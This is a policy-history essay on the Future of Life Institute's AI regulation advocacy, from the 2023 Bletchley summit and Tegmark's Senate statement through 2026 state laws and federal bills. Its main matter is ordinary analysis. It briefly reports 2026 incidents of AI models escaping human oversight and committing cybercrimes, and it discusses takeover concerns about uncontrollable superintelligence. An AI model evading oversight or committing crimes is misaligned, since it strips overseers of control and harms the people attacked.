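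Supporters of responsible scaling argued, as the podcast's host put it to Brakel, that comprehensive regulation might be better but probably wasn't going to happen, so it made sense to take what was politically feasible. Brakel answered that nobody could be sure what was feasible. In February, he said, he would have laughed at the idea of a government summit on AI safety that November, with more to follow. Because politicians were moving so fast, he doubted that it was the time for pragmatism.

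He was right that more had become politically possible, but this was weak evidence that the trend would continue, because a government faces much less opposition to holding a summit than to passing a licensing law. The participants in Donelan's roundtable sided with FLI on one point, agreeing that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace government standards.

Later events partly supported both sides. Company safety policies spread. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, covers policies from twelve companies, and eight of those policies include conditions for halting development. By July 2026, however, companies were backing away from their pledges while their models grew more capable, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FLI had identified this weakness, since a company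 that writes its own rules can also change them. But the policies also gave legislators a draft to work from, as Brakel had expected, and FLI itself used them that way in 2025.

### Outside verdicts

Some critics thought the summit focused too much on extreme risks. Martin argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that governments a decade or two earlier had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that hype about extinction would waste effort in the same way. The comparison is a good argument for fixing present problems, but one false alarm about computers is little evidence that the next warning is false. Martin still thought the summit worthwhile, though thin on detail, and he praised the decision to invite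 China.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that industry had completely captured the conversation, but she welcomed the late addition of nearer-term harms to the agenda. The declaration covers bias, privacy and deceptive content, though more briefly than frontier risks, so Tegmark's talk of a truce had some basis.

Others thought the summit was too weak. Perrigo noted that officials did not try to agree on enforceable limits, and protesters from the campaign group Pause AI stood at the gate asking for a halt to AI training. Yet some of the people most worried about catastrophe were pleased. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, called the event "phenomenal", though he said it laid the groundwork for policy and was not the place to make it. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, called the declaration an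 important step forward because it showed an international consensus on the risks. Whether these judgements of a first summit held up depended on what later summits did.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which extended the voluntary approach beyond the seven that had published policies for Bletchley. The scientific promises made at Bletchley fared better than the others. Bengio's group presented an interim version of its report at Seoul, and the full report came out in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Several safety institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco in November 2024.

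The French government held the AI Action Summit on 10–11 February 2025. FLI asked it to set red lines on five dangers: AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. FLI's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) also proposed new risk tiers and compared them to Anthropic's levels and to the American system for classifying drugs. The summit set no such red lines. Britain and the US declined to sign even its closing statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, so Britain had left the consensus within 15 months of hosting the Bletchley summit. India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. None of the three later summits created the global agency FLI had asked for.

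Without binding standards, FLI went back to publishing scorecards, this time of companies. Outside reviewers gave the grades, which was an improvement on 2023. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter 2025 edition, which covered eight companies. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that the industry was taking the grades more seriously, and that four of the five American companies now answered FLI's survey. By July 2026 seven reviewers were grading nine companies on 37 indicators, and existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. Axios reported the grades alongside a warning from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, that this might be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist.

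### FLI's account in 2025

Before the Paris summit, FLI reviewed the progress made since Bletchley. Its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three aims from 2023: to establish a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks were, to make explicit that the challenge was global, and to emphasise the need for a unified global response.

The 2025 list has three items only because it splits one of the original requests in two, and it omits the call for hard law. Bletchley was very nearly a complete success by that list, but it failed to meet the most demanding request on the original one.

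FLI still wanted legislation. In the same document it urged countries to write the Seoul commitments into law, and it claimed some of the credit for the rules on general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Tact towards Macron, the next host, may explain the omission, since the review appears in a set of requests to him. The letter of September 2023 is the better source for what FLI asked of Bletchley.

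## What Tegmark told the Senate and what followed

A week before the Bletchley summit, Tegmark made FLI's case for binding rules to the Senate. In his written statement, he asked for audits, licences and a federal regulator that would refuse any licence for superintelligence. Three years later, no American law requires a licence to train or release an AI model, though three states have passed weaker rules.

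### The forum on innovation

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (Schumer and his three co-hosts) published participant lists in 2024 that name 21 speakers for the 24 October forum and list Tegmark only at that forum. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* gives 23, probably by mistake. The guests included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, the chief executives of the AI company Cohere and the payments company Stripe, the president of the civil rights group NAACP, and two academics who had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

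Schumer asked who thought AI innovation would need significant federal funding, and everyone raised a hand, according to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of those academics, who spoke to TIME. The sums under discussion were $8 billion in the first year, $16 billion in the second and $32 billion in the third. The next day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, Schumer reported a consensus that government had to be involved in AI, which could mean funding it, regulating it or both.

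Regulation was more divisive. A week earlier Andreessen had published a manifesto against limits on technology. As Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) summarised it, AI might save lives, so a pause that let people die preventable deaths "is a form of murder". The argument leaves out any deaths AI might cause, which was the point in dispute. Many of the other business guests argued forcefully for regulation, which surprised Venkatasubramanian. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Miller that the tension was "very visible in the room" but did not seem insurmountable.

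Tegmark said afterwards that he had tried to raise the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence" and that another guest had shut him down. He told TIME it was like being in *Don't Look Up*, a film about people ignoring an approaching comet. In the Washington Examiner's milder version, a fellow speaker recommended not discussing the subject at that event. Both versions come from Tegmark, and neither names the other speaker, who may have thought that superintelligence did not belong in a session on innovation.

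Doomsday scenarios got their own forum six weeks later, without Tegmark. Schumer opened it by giving each of 17 guests 30 seconds to state the probability of an AI catastrophe. Russell told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any of the session.

### Three kinds of AI

Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that most of AI's benefits do not depend on its most dangerous form, that companies are racing to build that form anyway, and that regulation would protect innovation from the resulting disaster. He started by dividing AI into three kinds:

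- Narrow systems do a specific task or work in a specific field.
- Controllable general-purpose systems do many tasks, up to about the level of the brightest people, and may surpass them in some fields.
- Uncontrollable systems, or superintelligence, far exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks and so "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled by humans".

Tegmark's definition of superintelligence assumes that people could not control it, when he needed to show this. Whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves is an empirical question, and many AI developers are betting that they could.

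The categories also don't cover a system slightly better than the best humans at most tasks, or a general-purpose system well short of superintelligence that escapes its developers' control. Such escapes have already happened. In September 2026, FLI and other groups cited recent incidents of models escaping human oversight and even committing cybercrimes in a letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

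### Benefits without superintelligence

Tegmark wrote that, according to unnamed experts, the AI systems of 2023 could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet thought of and keep growth accelerating for decades. He concluded that nobody needed to build more powerful systems to get these benefits.

That was wrong about the systems of 2023. By late 2026, newer models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Aguirre said that a system like Anthropic's Mythos could find software vulnerabilities that had eluded experts for decades, which is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Nobody could have got these results from GPT-4, so a long pause at its level would have sacrificed real benefits, as Andreessen said, although FLI had asked for only six months.

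The newer models are consistent with Tegmark's more important claim, that people can have the benefits without superintelligence. They surpass the best humans in some fields but not in virtually all fields, so their abilities place them among his controllable general-purpose systems. The incidents of 2026 make it less certain that they are controllable.

After the forum, Tegmark told the Washington Examiner he was convinced that superintelligence could arrive within three years. It had not arrived when the three years ended in October 2026. He had said "could", so the forecast did not strictly fail, but it would have misled a senator who took it as a deadline. It was still a useful warning about the pace of progress, and far more urgent than the survey FLI had cited in September. By December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were writing "As we approach superintelligence", in a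 statement that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes.

### The race

Tegmark blamed the race towards superintelligence on investors and profit incentives. He called superintelligence the stated goal of the leading AI companies, but quoted only OpenAI, which had written in May 2023 that it would be difficult to stop anyone from creating it. To show that executives knew the danger, he quoted Altman's description of the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". He also cited a statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

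Tegmark told senators worried about China that the United States would gain nothing by being first to build something it could not control. This follows if superintelligence is uncontrollable, but a government that expected to keep control would still want to win, and would fear losing to a rival that kept control. His five recommendations to the Senate were all domestic, so they did little to address that fear, though FLI was pressing for international rules in Britain at the same time.

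### Three Mile Island

Finally, Tegmark argued that regulation helps innovation. He contrasted American aviation and medicine, which flourished under federal regulators, with social media, where companies deployed recommendation algorithms that society poorly understood and was not equipped to handle. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, which he wrote that better oversight could probably have prevented. The accident led to the "near-complete shuttering" of the American nuclear industry, and the government authorised no new plants for over 30 years.

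The history only partly supports him. Orders for American reactors had already collapsed by 1975, before the accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and construction costs were rising. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident made a recovery much harder, but dozens of reactors already under construction still opened in the following years.

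The reactor also had a federal licence. Tegmark complained, fairly, that oversight had been insufficient, but he was recommending licensing for AI, and his main example was a licensed technology that failed. He also acknowledged that the rules that followed the accident made new plants too expensive to build. His case therefore depends on early rules being better designed than rules made in a panic, which is plausible, but one accident isn't enough to establish it.

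Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which developed the faulty mechanism, had found the design problem before the accident, but the company had not told its customers. This supports his argument better. A duty to report safety problems might have prevented the meltdown without a new licensing system.

### The five recommendations

Tegmark asked the federal government to do five things:

1. **Audits and licences.** Highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow ones for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, would need an independent audit and a licence before deployment. Auditors would examine safety and security plans before training. Before release they would assess risk, reliability and ethics, and check that the expected benefits outweighed the harms. They would also consider the danger of publishing the model's weights, which the licence could restrict. Monitoring and reporting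 would continue for as long as the system existed.
2. **Security and registration.** Developers of advanced AI would have to meet cybersecurity standards. Anyone buying or renting large amounts of computing hardware, or conducting a large training run, would have to register.
3. **A federal authority.** One body would monitor, evaluate and regulate general-purpose AI and advise other agencies. Existing regulators would mostly keep responsibility for narrow AI in fields such as finance and health care.
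4. **Liability.** Developers of advanced general-purpose systems would be liable for the harm their systems caused. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI output, even when a user wrote the prompt.
5. **Research funding.** The government would spend more on technical safety, on ways to measure risk, and on countermeasures against misuse and unforeseen behaviour.

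The licensing proposal would require developers to prove a model suitable before deploying it, so a regulator would not have to show that the model was dangerous. This reduces the problem of recognising uncontrollable AI, at least once the model exists and auditors can test it.

Tegmark also wanted the regulator to refuse licences for *developing* uncontrollable AI. The regulator would have to predict from the plans whether a model would be superintelligent, and Tegmark gave no threshold for making that prediction. Six days later, FLI supplied computation thresholds in its Safety Standards Policy, though developers could stay below them by training models more efficiently.

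The refusal would last until people were "absolutely certain" that their protocols could keep such systems in check. In practice Tegmark was asking for a ban, because regulators of aircraft and medicines never reach absolute certainty.

Parts of this programme already had support in the Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing regime, and the Future of Life Institute cited their proposal in its joint letter with Encode Justice the next day.

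### Biden's order and the Senate roadmap

Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, and FLI called it a major first step towards regulation. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results, which covered part of the registration Tegmark wanted. It did not require a licence or an independent audit. Because it was not a statute, the next president could revoke it without Congress, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) recounts.

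Schumer's group published its roadmap for legislation in May 2024. The senators adopted the figure everyone had supported at the innovation forum, at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. Safety research was only one of many things the money would support.

The senators mostly asked committees to study the regulatory questions Tegmark had answered. They asked them to work out which circumstances would justify compulsory evaluation before release, and to consider whether liability law needed more standards. They also asked them to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) and estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be. The senators encouraged companies not to release systems that failed industry standards, but did not propose a licence or a new regulator.

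In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), Tegmark applauded the senators for recognising the risks of AGI, but complained that the United States was far behind Europe and needed to act sooner. This was a generous reading of the roadmap, which had left out most of what he asked for.

### State laws

States passed the first lasting rules. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in autumn 2025, requires companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers (2026) explains in *New York RAISE Act*.

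Illinois has gone furthest, with a July 2026 law that is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual company audit is still much weaker than Tegmark's proposal, under which each model would have to pass before anyone could use it.

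The incident reports come closest to the lesson Tegmark drew from Babcock & Wilcox. However, Congress could override all these rules, and in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI.

### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, almost exactly two years after the forum, FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Nearly 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including Bengio, Russell and eight Nobel laureates, Hinton among them. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who come from opposing sides of politics, also signed.

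Tegmark had already proposed something close to a prohibition in 2023, in the middle of a paragraph about licensing. That is the new statement's only demand. The statement also replaces his impossible standard of absolute certainty with scientific consensus, which is hard but possible to reach, and gives the public a say. It does not explain how a government would recognise superintelligence before someone had built it.

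### Federal action in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos changed the debate in Washington. The company chose not to release the model broadly in the spring because it could attack computer systems, and Hardin (2026), writing for FLI, pointed out that only the company's own decision had prevented a wide release. On 2 June Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Fortune (2026) reported that participation would be voluntary. The order also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, a clause that Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called the most important.

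Aguirre welcomed the order but asked for compulsory government review, with power to block models that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. This was less than Tegmark had wanted, since it left the government to identify the risk instead of making the developer prove the model suitable.

In September the Senate returned to the arguments of 2023. A draft bill would give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). FLI and its allies addressed their letter to Schumer, now minority leader, and his Republican counterpart, John Thune. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and wanted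 states to remain free to go further. A week later, lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Trump preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September he and their leaders signed a voluntary accord that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tegmark used that term for the systems he wanted to ban. If the agencies comply, they will use it for all AI, including the kinds he wanted to encourage.

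On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines under the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Tegmark wanted audits to determine whether a company could release a model, but no law gives these auditors that power.

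Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it the closest to Tegmark's licensing plan. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

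The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to build them. That would avoid the weakness in Tegmark's plan, because a regulator could slow the approach to superintelligence without identifying it in advance. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considered far too long.

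By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these bills. The table shows how much of Tegmark's programme had taken legal effect.

| What Tegmark recommended | What has taken legal effect | What Congress is considering |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits before release | Illinois requires annual audits of large developers from 2028 | Evaluation before release, in all three bills |
| Licences, with none for uncontrollable AI | Nothing | Licensing in MONITOR; a ban on superintelligence in the Sanders bill |
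| Monitoring and reporting after release | California requires incident reports, and New York will from January 2027 | Binding federal safety standards in SAFE AI |
| Cybersecurity standards, and registration of hardware and training runs | Biden's order required reports on large training runs until January 2025 | Limits on what goes into developing models, in SAFE AI |
| A federal authority for general-purpose AI | Nothing | A regulator in the Commerce Department, in all three bills |
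| Liability for developers, and a clearer Section 230 | Nothing at federal level | Liability for models' unintended actions, in SAFE AI |
| More money for safety research | The 2024 roadmap endorsed it, without legal force | Further funding would need an appropriation |
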